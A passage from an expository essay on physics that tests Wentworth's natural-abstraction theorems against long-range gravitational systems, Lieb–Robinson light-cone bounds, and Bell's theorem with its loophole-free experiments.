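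When two bodies with negative heat capacity exchange heat, the hotter one gets hotter as it loses energy and the colder one gets colder as it gains energy, so they don't reach a common temperature. The temperature of a cluster's core is therefore a poor guide to the temperature of its outskirts, and temperature, the standard example of a natural latent for a gas, fails the redundancy condition here.

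An isolated star cluster cannot reach thermal equilibrium, because some of its stars would be moving fast enough to escape. Hamilton and Fouvry calculate that about one in 140 would be if the stars' velocities were distributed like those in a gas at equilibrium.

### States that remember how they began

Initial conditions can also affect a long-range system for a very long time. Campa and colleagues describe quasi-stationary states, in which a system appears to have settled but is far from equilibrium. These states last longer in systems with more particles, and which one a system enters can depend strongly on its initial conditions. Mukamel's *Statistical Mechanics of systems with long range interactions* (2008) adds that, from some initial conditions, a system may never reach its state of maximum entropy.

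The Vlasov equation helps explain this memory. It moves the density f around without compressing it, so for every value η, the volume of position–velocity space in which f exceeds η never changes. The system therefore has infinitely many conserved quantities besides energy and particle number. If the successive blankets are snapshots of f, each of these quantities is a deterministic constraint of the kind that survives in the Telephone Theorem, and nothing in the theorem limits the summary to energy and particle number.

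In 1967 Lynden-Bell predicted the final state of a collapsing system by maximising its entropy while holding the whole list fixed. The method has had limited success. Nastac, Ginat and colleagues (2026), in *Violent relaxation redux*, argue that the list changes when N is finite. As the system collapses, gravity stretches f into filaments that become too fine for a finite number of particles to trace. Because the stretching is exponential, this takes only about ln N crossing times. The system then settles towards the state of maximum entropy for the new values on the list.

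They tested the idea with 100 simulations of 10 million particles moving along a line. Every run had the same mass, energy and initial ratio of kinetic to potential energy, but the particles began in ten patches placed at random, in different positions each time. At late times the density at any point depended mostly on the energy a particle there would have. The average density over the runs was close to the predicted state. Individual runs still had bumps left over from their own initial conditions, which lasted long after the mixing should have erased them.

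Mass and energy were therefore not enough to predict the outcome of a single run, but one curve, the density as a function of energy, gives most of what an observer would need. This curve is a far smaller summary than a function of position and velocity, though still larger than the summary of a gas. Nastac and colleagues have not yet tested the theory in three dimensions, where they hope it will explain why many galaxies and dark matter haloes have similar profiles.

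### What replaces sparseness

In these examples the summary comes from adding up many weak contributions. If N particles each contribute an amount of order 1/N, and the contributions are independent given the average field, their sum differs from its expected value by only about 1/√N. Two observers who sample different particles will therefore infer nearly the same field. This argument requires the contributions to be numerous, individually weak and nearly independent, but it does not require the interactions to be sparse.

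Gravity among a few bodies fails the first two requirements. Two bodies follow simple orbits, but the motion of three is generally chaotic. If three stars have similar masses, only two forces act on each, too few for a useful average. The relaxation formula isn't meant for so few bodies, but for N = 3 it gives a relaxation time of about a third of a crossing time, which correctly suggests that an average field would be useless from the start.

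A complete description of the three stars takes only 18 numbers, three for position and three for velocity for each star. But small errors grow exponentially, so predicting further ahead requires knowing these numbers to more digits. Over long times, an observer with imperfect measurements can rely mainly on the conserved quantities, such as total energy, momentum and angular momentum. From far enough away, the low-order multipole moments still summarise the stars' combined pull.

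Independence can fail even when N is large. Two stars in a tight orbit around each other stay correlated regardless of their cluster's average field, so a useful summary has to treat the pair as a unit.

The contributions must also be interchangeable, at least among particles with similar positions and velocities. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet, every spin interacts weakly with every other, as in the Curie–Weiss model, but the strength of each interaction is a fixed random number that may be positive or negative. At low temperatures the overall magnetisation stays close to zero, while each spin settles into a preferred direction that depends on its own interactions. The average over all the spins is then almost useless for predicting any one of them, and a summary that made the spins nearly independent would need about one number per spin.

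## Limits on the speed of influence: light cones and Lieb–Robinson bounds

In the Curie–Weiss magnet, every spin responds to every other without delay. In ordinary space, influence takes time to travel, and Wentworth uses this delay to explain why the world contains Markov blankets. How well the delay supports his explanation depends on how fast influence travels and how long two things have had to affect each other.

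### Light cones and domains of dependence

According to relativity, an event cannot affect anything at distance d until a time d/c has passed, where c is the speed of light. The events it can affect form its future light cone, and the events that can affect it form its past light cone. Two events are spacelike separated if neither lies in the other's light cone.

Suppose that someone records the electric and magnetic fields, and any charges, throughout a ball of radius R at time zero. The record fixes what happens at the centre until time R/c, because nothing from outside can get there sooner. At distance s from the centre it fixes events until time (R − s)/c. This cone-shaped part of spacetime is the ball's domain of dependence. For fields in empty space, the proof keeps track of energy:

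1. Take two solutions of Maxwell's equations that agree inside the ball at time zero. The equations are linear, so the difference between the solutions is also a solution, and it starts with no field in the ball.

2. Electromagnetic energy flows no faster than c. The power crossing each unit of area is never more than c times the energy density.

3. Let the ball's surface shrink inwards at speed c. Energy from outside cannot overtake the surface, so the energy of the difference inside it cannot rise.

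4. That energy starts at zero and cannot be negative, so it stays at zero. The two solutions therefore agree throughout the cone.

In a classical theory, then, the data in the ball screen off its domain of dependence from everything else at time zero. If independent noise acts at every point, two regions at time T that are more than 2cT apart are independent given the state of all space at time zero. Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem gives a similar result, with a speed limit of one edge per step instead of c.

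These blankets are enormous on a human scale. To be certain of what will happen in a room over the next second, a physicist would need data from as far as 300,000 km away, most of the distance to the Moon. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, so the relativistic limit rules out very little influence between objects that exist together on Earth for even a tenth of a second. Any tighter limit must come from the matter that carries the influence. Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023), in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics*, give the example of an orchestra, whose music reaches the audience at about a millionth of the speed of light.

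### Measurements that commute

Quantum theory represents each measurable quantity, or observable, by an operator. The commutator of two operators, [A,B] = AB − BA, measures how much their order matters. In quantum field theory, a rule called microcausality requires the commutator of any two observables at spacelike separation to be zero.

The rule prevents signalling. Suppose Alice acts on the particles near her, and the theory describes her action by an operator U with U†U = 1. The average result of Bob's measurement B, which was ⟨B⟩ before she acted, is now ⟨U†BU⟩. If U commutes with B, then U†BU = U†UB = B, so Bob's average stays the same whatever Alice does.

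The results can still be correlated under microcausality. Two qubits (quantum systems with two states each) can share the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If Alice measures hers and finds 0, Bob will also find 0, however far away he is. Bell's theorem concerns whether anything in the qubits' shared past can screen off such results from each other.

### A speed limit without relativity

Physicists who model solids usually leave relativity out and place atoms or spins at fixed sites. Even if only neighbouring sites interact, such a model has no strict equivalent of the speed of light, as *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2010) explains. But in 1972 Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved that it has an approximate one. Let A(t) be the observable A at time t, expressed in terms of the observables at time zero. For short-range interactions of limited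 strength,

‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ C e^(−(d − vt)/ξ)

where d is the distance between A and B, and the double bars stand for the largest value that the commutator can take in any state. C, v and ξ do not depend on the size of the system. The speed v is the Lieb–Robinson speed. ξ is here the distance over which influence fades outside the cone, and it need not equal the correlation length.

The proof relies on each step of distance adding one power of time to the bound on influence. A simple case is a row of spins in which each pair of neighbours interacts with strength at most h, in units where ħ = 1.

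1. At time zero, A acts only on spin 0, so it commutes with every observable of spin r.

2. Expand A(t) in powers of t. Each further power adds a commutator with one more interaction, which extends the observable by at most one spin. Nothing reaches spin r before the r-th power.

3. To get there, r interactions have to act in order along the row. Only a fraction 1/r! of all the possible sets of times puts them in the right order, and each interaction contributes a factor of at most 2h.

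4. Many other terms involve interactions among spins that A(t) has already reached. There are too many of these to add up one by one, but together they only rotate the observable and cannot make it larger, so they drop out of the bound.

If A and B each have a largest value of 1, half the size of the commutator lies between 0 and 1. The argument shows that this half is at most

(2ht)ʳ/r! = e^(−r) (2eht)ʳ/r! ≤ e^(−(r − vt)), with v = 2eh

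The last step holds because (2eht)ʳ/r! is one term in the series for e^(2eht). So v is about 5.4h spins per unit of time, and ξ is one spacing.

At time t = 5/h, for example, the expression (2ht)ʳ/r! is about 10⁻⁸ at a distance of 40 spins and 0.004 at 30. At 20 spins it is 41, which does not restrict a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

The true speed is often lower than v. For a single particle hopping along a row, a similar count of paths also gives a bound of 2eh, and a more careful count gives eh, or about 2.7h, but the exact top speed is 2h. Chen and colleagues estimate that speeds in typical solids are between a thousandth and a hundredth of the speed of light.

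The bound also gives the dynamics something like a Markov blanket. Let a layer M lie between a left region L and a right region R. Over a short time, evolving all three together is almost the same as evolving M and R together, undoing the evolution of M alone, and then evolving L and M together:

U(L,M,R) ≈ U(L,M) U(M)⁻¹ U(M,R)

The error shrinks exponentially as M gets wider. When M is a blanket, a probability distribution factorises in the same way, as P(l,m,r) = P(l,m) P(m,r)/P(m). Computer scientists use the quantum version to split a large simulation into small blocks, so that the number of operations on a quantum computer grows roughly as the number of sites times the simulated time. But the quantum formula describes how a state changes, and does not remove correlations L and R had at the start.

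### Exact cones and typical cones

The cone in Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem has a sharp edge because his sampler runs in discrete steps. In continuous time, the series describing the evolution contains every power of t from the first instant, so a tiny influence can extend beyond the cone. One commenter on the theorem pointed out that quantum physicists study similar networks in work on "scrambling", in which local information spreads over so many particles that no small group of them reveals it. The commenter added that disturbances typically travel more slowly than the maximum speed, so correlations just inside the edge of the cone are almost zero.

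A circuit of random operations on a row of qubits illustrates the gap. Each step applies random operations to neighbouring pairs, with the pairs shifted by one site from the previous step. An observable can grow by at most one site per step at each end. In Chen and colleagues' calculation, a random operation on the pair at the observable's outer edge gives 15 basic operators on that pair equal average weight. Of these, 12 act on the outer qubit and three act only on the inner one. The edge therefore advances with probability 4/5 and retreats with probability 1/5, so its average speed is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5 of the maximum.

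Typical and extreme behaviour differ modestly here, but with long-range forces the difference can determine whether a useful light cone exists.

### Forces that fall off as a power of distance

If distant spins interact directly, influence no longer has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Suppose the interaction between two spins a distance r apart in D dimensions has strength at most 1/r^α. In the mid-2000s Matthew Hastings and Tohru Koma showed that for α above D the commutator is at most a constant times (e^(λt) − 1)/r^α. This bound still allows the reach of an influence to grow exponentially with time. *Nearly-linear light cones in long-range interacting quantum systems* (2014) ruled out exponential growth for α above 2D. Tomotaka Kuwahara and Keiji Saito later proved that the cone is linear for α above 2D + 1, meaning that the reach grows in proportion to time. Tran and colleagues,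 in *The Lieb-Robinson light cone for power-law interactions* (2021), showed that for α between 2D and 2D + 1 an influence needs a time of at least about r^(α−2D) to travel a distance r.

The number 2D comes from spins acting together. If two blocks of Lᴰ spins each are about L apart, and each block is in a superposition of "all up" and "all down", the L²ᴰ interactions between them add up to a strength of about L^(2D−α). One block can therefore affect the other in a time of about L^(α−2D). For α below 2D + 1 and large L, this is faster than passing a signal from neighbour to neighbour.

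Someone would have to prepare such superpositions very carefully. Shou, Le and colleagues (*Optimal Frobenius light cones for power-law systems in any dimension*, 2026) asked instead how fast influence spreads when the size of the commutator is averaged over all states. The L²ᴰ interactions then add up roughly as if they had random signs, to a strength of about L^(D−α), so the time needed is about L^(α−D). The average cone is therefore linear for α above D + 1. Earlier work had proved this only in one dimension. To extend the proof, Shou and colleagues limited the few exceptionally large interaction energies in each block and showed that this hardly changes the average.

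| Range of α | Least time to travel a distance r, in the worst case | Least time on average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2D + 1 | proportional to r | proportional to r |
| 2D to 2D + 1 | r^(α−2D) | proportional to r |
| D + 1 to 2D | a power of ln r | proportional to r |
| D to D + 1 | a power of ln r | r^(α−D) |
| D/2 to D | shrinks as the system grows | a constant or a power of ln r |
| Below D/2 | shrinks as the system grows | shrinks as the system grows |

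These scalings leave out small corrections and the exact boundaries between the ranges.

Coulomb's and Newton's laws have α = 1 in three dimensions, so they fall in the bottom row. Even on average, the minimum time for influence to spread across a system of width L shrinks as L^(−1/2), so influence can cross a system 100 times wider in a tenth of the time. No version of the theorem gives a light cone for an instantaneous Coulomb force. A model has to include the electromagnetic field to recover a maximum speed.

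Influence is more limited between neutral atoms, whose van der Waals attraction has α = 6. This is exactly 2D, where the worst-case reach is no longer limited to a power of time. But averaged over all states with equal weight, as at an extremely high temperature, the light cone is linear for any α above 4. This average may be a poor guide to cold matter.

Shou and colleagues' result also fits the behaviour of mean-field systems. If every pair of N spins interacts with equal strength, α is zero and the least average time is proportional to 1/√N. Dividing the interactions by N, as the Curie–Weiss model does, makes every process N times slower, so the least time becomes proportional to √N. In a large mean-field magnet, a typical spin therefore takes a very long time to noticeably affect another.

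### Particles that crowd together

The standard Lieb–Robinson theorems also do not cover lattice models that include the electromagnetic field. They assume that each site has a limited number of states and that each interaction has a limited strength. Neither assumption holds for photons, which are bosons, so any number of them can share the same state. Relativity still limits real light to c, but lattice models of bosons require separate proofs of a speed limit.

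Crowding can speed up signals because bosons hop more readily onto sites that already hold bosons. According to *Lieb-Robinson bounds for Bose-Hubbard Hamiltonians via path expansions* (2026), Kuwahara, Vu and Saito showed that in models with finite-range interactions the speed grows no faster than about t^(D−1). Chen and colleagues describe how to reach this limit, starting with one boson per site. In the first half of a period T, bosons gather onto a line from the surrounding sites until each site on the line holds about T^(D−1). In the second half, a signal travels along the line at a speed proportional to that number. In typical states of a fixed density, the top speed is constant.

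Rubiliani, Shang and Kuwahara (2026), in *Lieb-Robinson Light Cones in Long-Range Bosonic Systems*, combined crowding with long-range forces. On a two-dimensional lattice with α = 4.8 and an interaction proportional to the square of the number of bosons at each end, a signal can travel about t^6.25 in time t. For spins with the same α, the limit is about t^1.25. Both results assume a limited density of bosons at the start, because these models have no speed limit if crowding is unlimited.

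### Measuring the cones

Cheneau, Barmettler and colleagues (2011), in *Light-cone-like spreading of correlations in a quantum many-body system*, were the first to observe a cone of this kind. They used a lattice of laser light to hold rubidium atoms in rows of 10 to 18, one atom per site and 532 nanometres apart. The lattice was deep enough to keep nearly all the atoms in place. They then made it shallower within about 100 microseconds, which let atoms tunnel to neighbouring sites at a rate set by an energy J. When an atom tunnels, it leaves an empty site and creates a doubly occupied one, and these two disturbances can travel apart along the row.

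After a variable delay, the experimenters froze the atoms again and recorded which sites held an odd number. For sites two to six apart, the time at which their correlation peaked increased steadily with distance. At three different final depths, the correlations spread at speeds of 5.0 ± 0.2, 5.6 ± 0.5 and 5.0 ± 0.2, in units of Ja/ħ, where a is the spacing between sites. The predicted maximum was just under 6, the sum of about 4 for the doubly occupied site and 2 for the empty one.

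The two speeds add because the correlation comes from a source between the sites. In a more extreme case from Chen and colleagues, a device entangles the two middle spins of a row and moves their states to opposite ends. The end spins become maximally entangled in the time a signal takes to cover half the row. An observable at one end still commutes with every observable of the spin at the other, so neither end has influenced the other. As with the pair of gloves in separate boxes, the correlation comes from a shared past, and the speed limit only restricts how far apart the two ends can be after a given time.

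Experimenters can choose the range of the forces between trapped ions. In *Non-local propagation of correlations in long-range interacting quantum systems*, Richerme, Gong and colleagues (2014) used lasers to make the spins in a chain of 11 ytterbium ions interact with a strength of about J/r^α, where r is the separation in sites. They tested α = 0.63, 0.83, 1.00 and 1.19. In each run, they started with all the spins pointing down, switched on the interactions, waited and photographed the spins. They repeated this 4,000 times for each waiting time.

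To trace the edge of the cone, they recorded when the correlation at each distance reached a fixed value. For α below 1, the edge accelerated. With an Ising interaction, its speed exceeded 12eJ, or about 33 sites per time 1/J, for all but the shortest-range forces. No correlation could spread that fast if only neighbouring ions interacted. The direct force between two distant ions is enough to explain this, since it alone correlates them in a time proportional to r^α.

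At α = 1.19, with a different interaction known as XY, the edge again sped up, which no theory at the time predicted. The later proofs allow it, since in one dimension an α between 1 and 2 lets the reach grow faster than linearly with time, even on average. Still, 11 ions are too few to establish how a cone grows over long distances. Richerme and colleagues' numerical calculations showed the same acceleration for up to 22 spins, but they could not tell whether it would continue beyond about 30.

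In *Observation of entanglement propagation in a quantum many-body system*, Jurcevic and colleagues (2014) flipped one spin instead of disturbing the whole chain. They watched wave packets travel away from that spin in both directions, entangling pairs of spins on opposite sides. The review *Long-range interacting quantum systems* (2021) describes the version with 15 ions, in which they flipped the central spin. For α below 1, a light cone calculated from the forces between neighbours alone did not match the observations well.

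### Inside the cone

A speed limit restricts what two places can share only until a signal has had time to travel between them. Sound crosses a five-metre room in about 15 milliseconds, and objects in the room usually stay there much longer.

Another result limits how fast a region can become entangled with its surroundings. Each interaction across the boundary creates entanglement at a rate at most proportional to the interaction's strength. For a cube with L sites along each edge and interactions only between neighbours, 6L² interactions cross the surface, so the total entanglement created after time t is at most a constant times L²t. A cube of L³ qubits can share at most about L³ bits of entanglement, so fully entangling it at the maximum rate takes a time proportional to L, about as long as a signal takes to cross it.

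One commenter on the Lightcone Theorem objected that the theorem only discards information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that noise in the sampler also wipes out a lot of information that could have been relevant. That loss happens inside the light cone, where the speed limit has no effect.

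## Bell's theorem: correlations that no hidden common cause screens off

Even with a speed limit on influence, distant events can be correlated if something in their shared past affected both. The gloves in Lima and Oslo form a pair because someone packed them together, and the packing screens off one glove from the other. In Wentworth's causal graphs, every correlation between distant events is assumed to have a common cause of this kind. In 1964 John Bell proved that some correlations between entangled particles have no such cause, unless one of a few plausible assumptions is false.

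### Common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined both lamps in a room going out at the same moment. Few people would suppose that two bulbs had burned out together by chance, and most would look for a blown fuse. The rule behind this reaction is Reichenbach's common cause principle: if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. A complete account C of that cause also screens off the events from each other:

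P(a,b|C) = P(a|C) P(b|C)

The principle has exceptions. Ismael and Schaffer, in *Quantum Holism*, cite Elliott Sober's example of British bread prices and the water level in Venice, which are correlated only because both have been rising. They still think it reasonable to look for a common cause by default, since the exceptions are few.

Causal graphs build in the principle. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) explains that variables without parents in such a graph are independent by definition. Two variables can therefore be correlated only if one is an ancestor of the other or they share an ancestor. Local causality adds the rule from relativity that an arrow can lead from an event only to something in its future light cone. So if Alice and Bob measure two particles too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time, arrows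 into Alice's outcome a can come only from her setting x and the shared past λ, and arrows into Bob's outcome b only from his setting y and λ.

### The CHSH inequality

In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt put Bell's result into a form that laboratories could test. Alice and Bob each choose setting 0 or 1 and record +1 or −1. After many rounds they calculate E(x,y), the average of the product ab, for each pair of settings, and combine the four averages:

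S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Each average lies between −1 and 1, so S can be no larger than 4 by arithmetic alone. If a common cause explains the correlations, S can be no larger than 2, as the following steps show.

1. *Premise: single outcomes.* Each measurement has exactly one result, so ab is a definite number in every round, and E(x,y) = Σ ab P(a,b|x,y).

2. Sort the rounds by the value of λ. The rules of probability give E(x,y) = Σ P(λ|x,y) Σ ab P(a,b|x,y,λ), where the outer sum runs over λ and the inner one over a and b.

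3. *Premise: factorisation.* Given λ, P(a,b|x,y,λ) = P(a|x,λ) P(b|y,λ). The inner sum is then the product of Alice's average outcome, A(x), and Bob's, B(y). Both depend on λ and lie between −1 and 1.

4. *Premise: independent settings.* The settings reveal nothing about λ, so P(λ|x,y) = P(λ). All four averages now use the same weights, and S = Σ P(λ) [A(0)B(0) + A(0)B(1) + A(1)B(0) − A(1)B(1)].

5. The bracket equals A(0)[B(0) + B(1)] + A(1)[B(0) − B(1)]. This is at most |B(0) + B(1)| + |B(0) − B(1)|, which is twice the larger of |B(0)| and |B(1)| and so no more than 2.

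6. An average of numbers that never exceed 2 cannot exceed 2 either. Hence S ≤ 2.

The proof allows λ to be arbitrarily complicated, up to the state of the whole shared past. It also allows the outcomes to be random given λ, because A and B are averages. Physicists often describe the theorem as a choice between locality and "realism", but Wood and Spekkens complain that the meaning of "realism" here has never been clear. They prefer to ask which causal explanations of the correlations are possible.

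### What quantum theory predicts

The standard example is a pair of spins in the singlet state, (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2. If Alice and Bob measure along the same axis, their results are always opposite. In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued from perfect correlations of this sort that quantum theory is incomplete. They reasoned that because Alice can predict Bob's result with certainty without touching his particle, the result must have been fixed all along, and quantum theory leaves it out.

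A common cause can explain these results as long as Alice and Bob both choose between the same two perpendicular axes. The source could assign one particle a random outcome for each axis and its partner the opposite outcomes. Alice and Bob would then always disagree when their axes match, and their results would be unrelated when the axes differ, as quantum theory predicts.

The explanation fails once Bob tilts his axes.

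1. If Alice finds "up", Bob's spin is certain to be "down" along her axis.

2. For an axis at angle θ to hers, quantum theory then gives Bob "down" with probability cos²(θ/2) and "up" with probability sin²(θ/2).

3. The average product is therefore E = sin²(θ/2) − cos²(θ/2) = −cos θ.

4. Let Alice's axes point at 0° and 90°, for settings 0 and 1, and Bob's at 225° and 135°. The two axes are 135° apart for three of the four pairs of settings, which gives E = 1/√2. When both settings are 1 they are 45° apart, which gives E = −1/√2.

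5. All four terms of S now contribute 1/√2, so S = 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83.

Boris Tsirelson later proved that no quantum state can exceed this value. The result can also be stated as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their outcomes agree, except when both settings are 1, in which case their outcomes must differ. *Optimal statistical analyses of Bell experiments* (Gill, 2022) gives the best possible winning rates as 75% with a local common cause and about 85% with entangled particles.

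### The experiments

A value of S above 2 rules out a common cause only if no fault in the experiment, known as a loophole, could have produced it. If the laboratories are too close together, one side's setting might affect the other's result. If the settings are predictable, a hidden cause might depend on them. If the detectors miss many particles, discarding the incomplete rounds can create a correlation, just as learning whether two coins match makes the coins dependent. In a 1998 experiment in Innsbruck, Gregor Weihs and colleagues found S = 2.73, but Gill notes that they detected only about 5% of the photons. The usual form of the test needs about 83%.

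In 2015, three teams each ran an experiment that closed all these loopholes at once, as far as an experiment can. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) describes one that used electrons in two diamonds on opposite sides of the Delft campus. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons met at a station in between. A particular pattern of detections there signalled that the electrons had become entangled, so the experimenters never had to discard a round because a particle had gone missing. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the diamonds, and each side chose its setting and finished its measurement within that time. The entanglement signal was so rare that 220 hours of running produced only 245 rounds. A local common cause would produce a result at least this extreme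 with a probability of at most 3.9%.

The other two teams used photons and had far more data. *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in the sub-basement of Vienna's Hofburg castle. *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports one at the US standards institute in Boulder, Colorado, with Alice and Bob about 185 metres apart. Both teams used inequalities that count a missing photon as an outcome. With partly entangled photons, these inequalities require only two-thirds of the photons to be detected. Gill converted both teams' results into values of S.

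| Experiment | Particles | Distance | S | Detection loophole closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | Electrons in diamond | 1,280 m | 2.42 ± 0.20 | Yes |
| Vienna, 2015 | Photons | 58 m | 2.000028 | Yes |
| Boulder, 2015 | Photons | 185 m | 2.000092 | Yes |
| Zurich, 2023 | Superconducting circuits | 33 m | 2.0747 ± 0.0033 | Yes |
| Padua, 2026 | Photons | 49 m | 2.583 ± 0.002 | No |

The Vienna and Boulder values are close to 2 because most rounds contained no photons. In Vienna, only about one laser pulse in 290 created a pair. In an empty round, both sides record "nothing" whatever their settings. This counts as agreement, so empty rounds alone would give exactly 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The excess over 2 comes from the few remaining rounds, but there is enough data to make chance an implausible explanation. Giustina and colleagues calculate that a local common cause would produce their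 result with a probability of at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹, and they say an unnoticed flaw in the apparatus is a bigger worry than the statistics.

In 2023 physicists at ETH Zurich entangled two superconducting circuits at opposite ends of a 30-metre link cooled to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero. They ran about a million rounds in 20 minutes, and each round ended two nanoseconds before light could have carried information about a measurement setting from one end to the other. *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits* (2024) describes another experiment over a 30-metre link, in which experimenters used the correlations to certify that the circuits shared an entangled state, without relying on a description of how the devices work.

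The largest S in the table comes from Vijayadharan, Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints*. They encoded each photon's state in whether it arrived early or late. Earlier tests of this type usually discarded photons that took the wrong path through the receiver, so a hidden cause could have produced the correlations by affecting which photons were kept. In this test, a fast switch at each receiver sends every photon along the right path. But too many photons are still lost before detection, so the result depends on the assumption that the detected ones are typical.

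No experiment can remove every assumption. A measurement might not be over when the detector's signal is recorded, which would leave more time for an influence to pass. *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole* (Agüero, Bourdieu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility. The measurement settings could also share a common cause with the particles, however carefully experimenters choose the settings. To choose settings, Shalm and colleagues combined two physical random number generators with the digits of π and bits taken from films and television shows. In November 2016, according to *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026), about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices for 13 experiments on five continents.

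### What fails in the argument for abstractions

Bell's theorem compares four experiments, one for each pair of settings. For any one of them alone, a classical mediator exists. If Alice and Bob never change their settings, their outcomes a and b are two ordinary random variables, and a screens them off from each other, since someone who knows a can learn nothing more about it from b. If they also measure along the same axis, b is always −a, so either outcome determines the other and a is an exact natural latent of one bit.

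At the angles that give S = 2√2, the two outcomes share 0.40 bits of information. Knowing one leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the other, so they have no exact natural latent. The same is true of two noisy readings of one coin, which nobody considers a threat to locality. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers any probability distribution over the observables, whatever physics produced it, so it still holds for these outcomes.

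Now suppose the settings vary and the observables are the two laboratories' full records, (x,a) and (y,b). Alice's record can again serve as a mediator, but it contains her setting. Any variable Λ that makes the records independent satisfies the factorisation premise, P(a,b|x,y,Λ) = P(a|x,Λ) P(b|y,Λ). If Λ were also independent of the settings, S could not exceed 2. An S above 2 therefore means that every mediator between the records contains information about the settings, so no mediator can be a feature of the particles that was fixed before the settings were chosen and independently of those choices.

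Suppose every round had four definite answers, one for each setting on each side, including the settings nobody measured. In the quantum case, Alice's answer for setting 0 agrees with each of Bob's answers 85.4% of the time, and her answer for setting 1 agrees with his answer for setting 0 equally often. Each of these three agreements fails in 14.6% of rounds, so Alice's and Bob's answers for setting 1 could differ in at most 3 × 14.6%, or 44%, of rounds. Quantum theory predicts that they differ in 85%. Each pair of answers, one from each side, has a well-defined distribution, but no joint distribution of all four answers is consistent with these pairwise distributions. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, if neither side can signal to the other, such a joint distribution exists exactly when S and its variants (obtained by relabelling settings and outcomes) are all at most 2.

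An experimenter can still form a compact summary despite Bell's result. If the apparatus does not drift, the rounds are independent given the probabilities of the outcomes for each pair of settings. Gill notes that these 16 probabilities depend on only eight free numbers when neither side can signal. Any large batch of rounds gives good estimates of all eight, so they are nearly a natural latent for two batches, like the bias of a coin flipped many times. Two physicists who analysed different halves of the Zurich data would get nearly the same eight numbers.

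### Which causal model survives

Wentworth introduces the Telephone Theorem by supposing "a giant causal model representing the low-level physics of our universe". On the weakest reading, this model only factorises a probability distribution over events, including the choice of measurement settings, and its arrows need not represent causes. A reader of his post suggested that the proof assumes no more than this. Bell's theorem does not rule out such a model, because any joint distribution factorises along some graph. But on this reading, the speed of light no longer guarantees that the graph is sparse or that blankets separate distant variables.

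On the stronger reading, which Wentworth's appeal to local physics seems to require, each node is a classical variable at a place and time, arrows stay inside light cones, and the graph shows what would happen if someone intervened. If measurement settings are freely chosen and each measurement has a single outcome, such a graph implies S ≤ 2, so the experiments rule it out.

How much this damages Wentworth's blankets depends on where they lie. One possible blanket is a surface in spacetime that surrounds Alice's laboratory throughout the experiment and closes after she has written down her result. Her setting and outcome cross the surface as ordinary records, so they are part of the blanket, and given those records her result adds no information about Bob's. A surface that closes just before her measurement fails, because no list of classical facts about what had entered the laboratory by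 then, if it is independent of the settings, would make her outcome independent of Bob's. Wentworth's nested spheres in spacetime are of the first kind, so his chain can still hold even though the graph he uses to justify it does not.

The graph also survives if its nodes can be quantum systems. Physicists have developed quantum causal models, which keep Bell's arrows and change what flows along them. A classical common cause predicts

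P(a,b|x,y) = Σ P(λ) P(a|x,λ) P(b|y,λ)

and a quantum one predicts

P(a,b|x,y) = Tr[ρ (Eₐ|ₓ ⊗ F_b|y)]

where ρ is the joint state that the source prepares, and the operators E and F represent Alice's and Bob's measurements. The source is still independent of the settings, and neither measurement affects the other. If ρ is a mixture of separate states for the two particles, the quantum formula reduces to the classical one, so only entangled states can violate the inequality. The price is that ρ does not screen anything off in the ordinary sense. Someone who knows it exactly still finds the outcomes correlated, and there is no further value of λ to condition on. A quantum version of the Telephone Theorem would therefore need its own definition of a blanket, which is a live question for matter that contains a lot of entanglement.

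### No signals, and the problem of fine-tuning

Entanglement does not let Alice send Bob a message, because their measurements commute, so his record carries no information about her setting. Someone with access only to Bob's laboratory can therefore ignore Alice's. The correlation becomes visible only when someone compares the two records, which have to travel by ordinary means. This is a substantial point in Wentworth's favour, since his abstractions summarise information that reaches distant observers.

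It also creates a difficulty for explaining the correlations with a faster-than-light cause. In a simple model of this kind, a fair coin decides Alice's outcome, and a hidden signal carries her outcome and setting to Bob's particle. His outcome then agrees with hers 85.4% of the time, unless both settings are 1, in which case it differs from hers 85.4% of the time. The model gives S = 2√2, and Bob's outcomes are evenly split whichever setting Alice chooses. But the even split depends on the coin being exactly fair. If the coin came up +1 in 60% of rounds, Bob, using setting 1, would see +1 in 57% of rounds when Alice chose setting 0 and in 43% when she chose setting 1. Over many rounds, Alice could use her choice of setting to send Bob a message faster than light.

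Wood and Spekkens call this fine-tuning, because the influence is real but the model's parameters must be chosen so that its effect on Bob's statistics cancels. They argue that a good causal explanation should not rely on such cancellations, and that the causal graph should account for any independence between variables. Applied to the independences in a Bell test, this rule excludes faster-than-light influences, so local causality follows from it and need not be assumed. The rule also counts against models in which a common cause affects the settings or influences run backwards in time without forming loops.

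Their paper also raises a problem for causal learning. The standard algorithms for inferring a causal graph from data look only at which variables are independent of which. Near-perfect singlet pairs give the same independences whether Bob uses Alice's axes, where a classical common cause can explain the correlations, or the tilted ones, where it can't, so these algorithms return the same graphs in both cases. A mind that learned causes this way could settle on a hidden common cause that cannot produce the data. To avoid this, it would also have to check how strong the correlations are.

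### Hidden variables at a price

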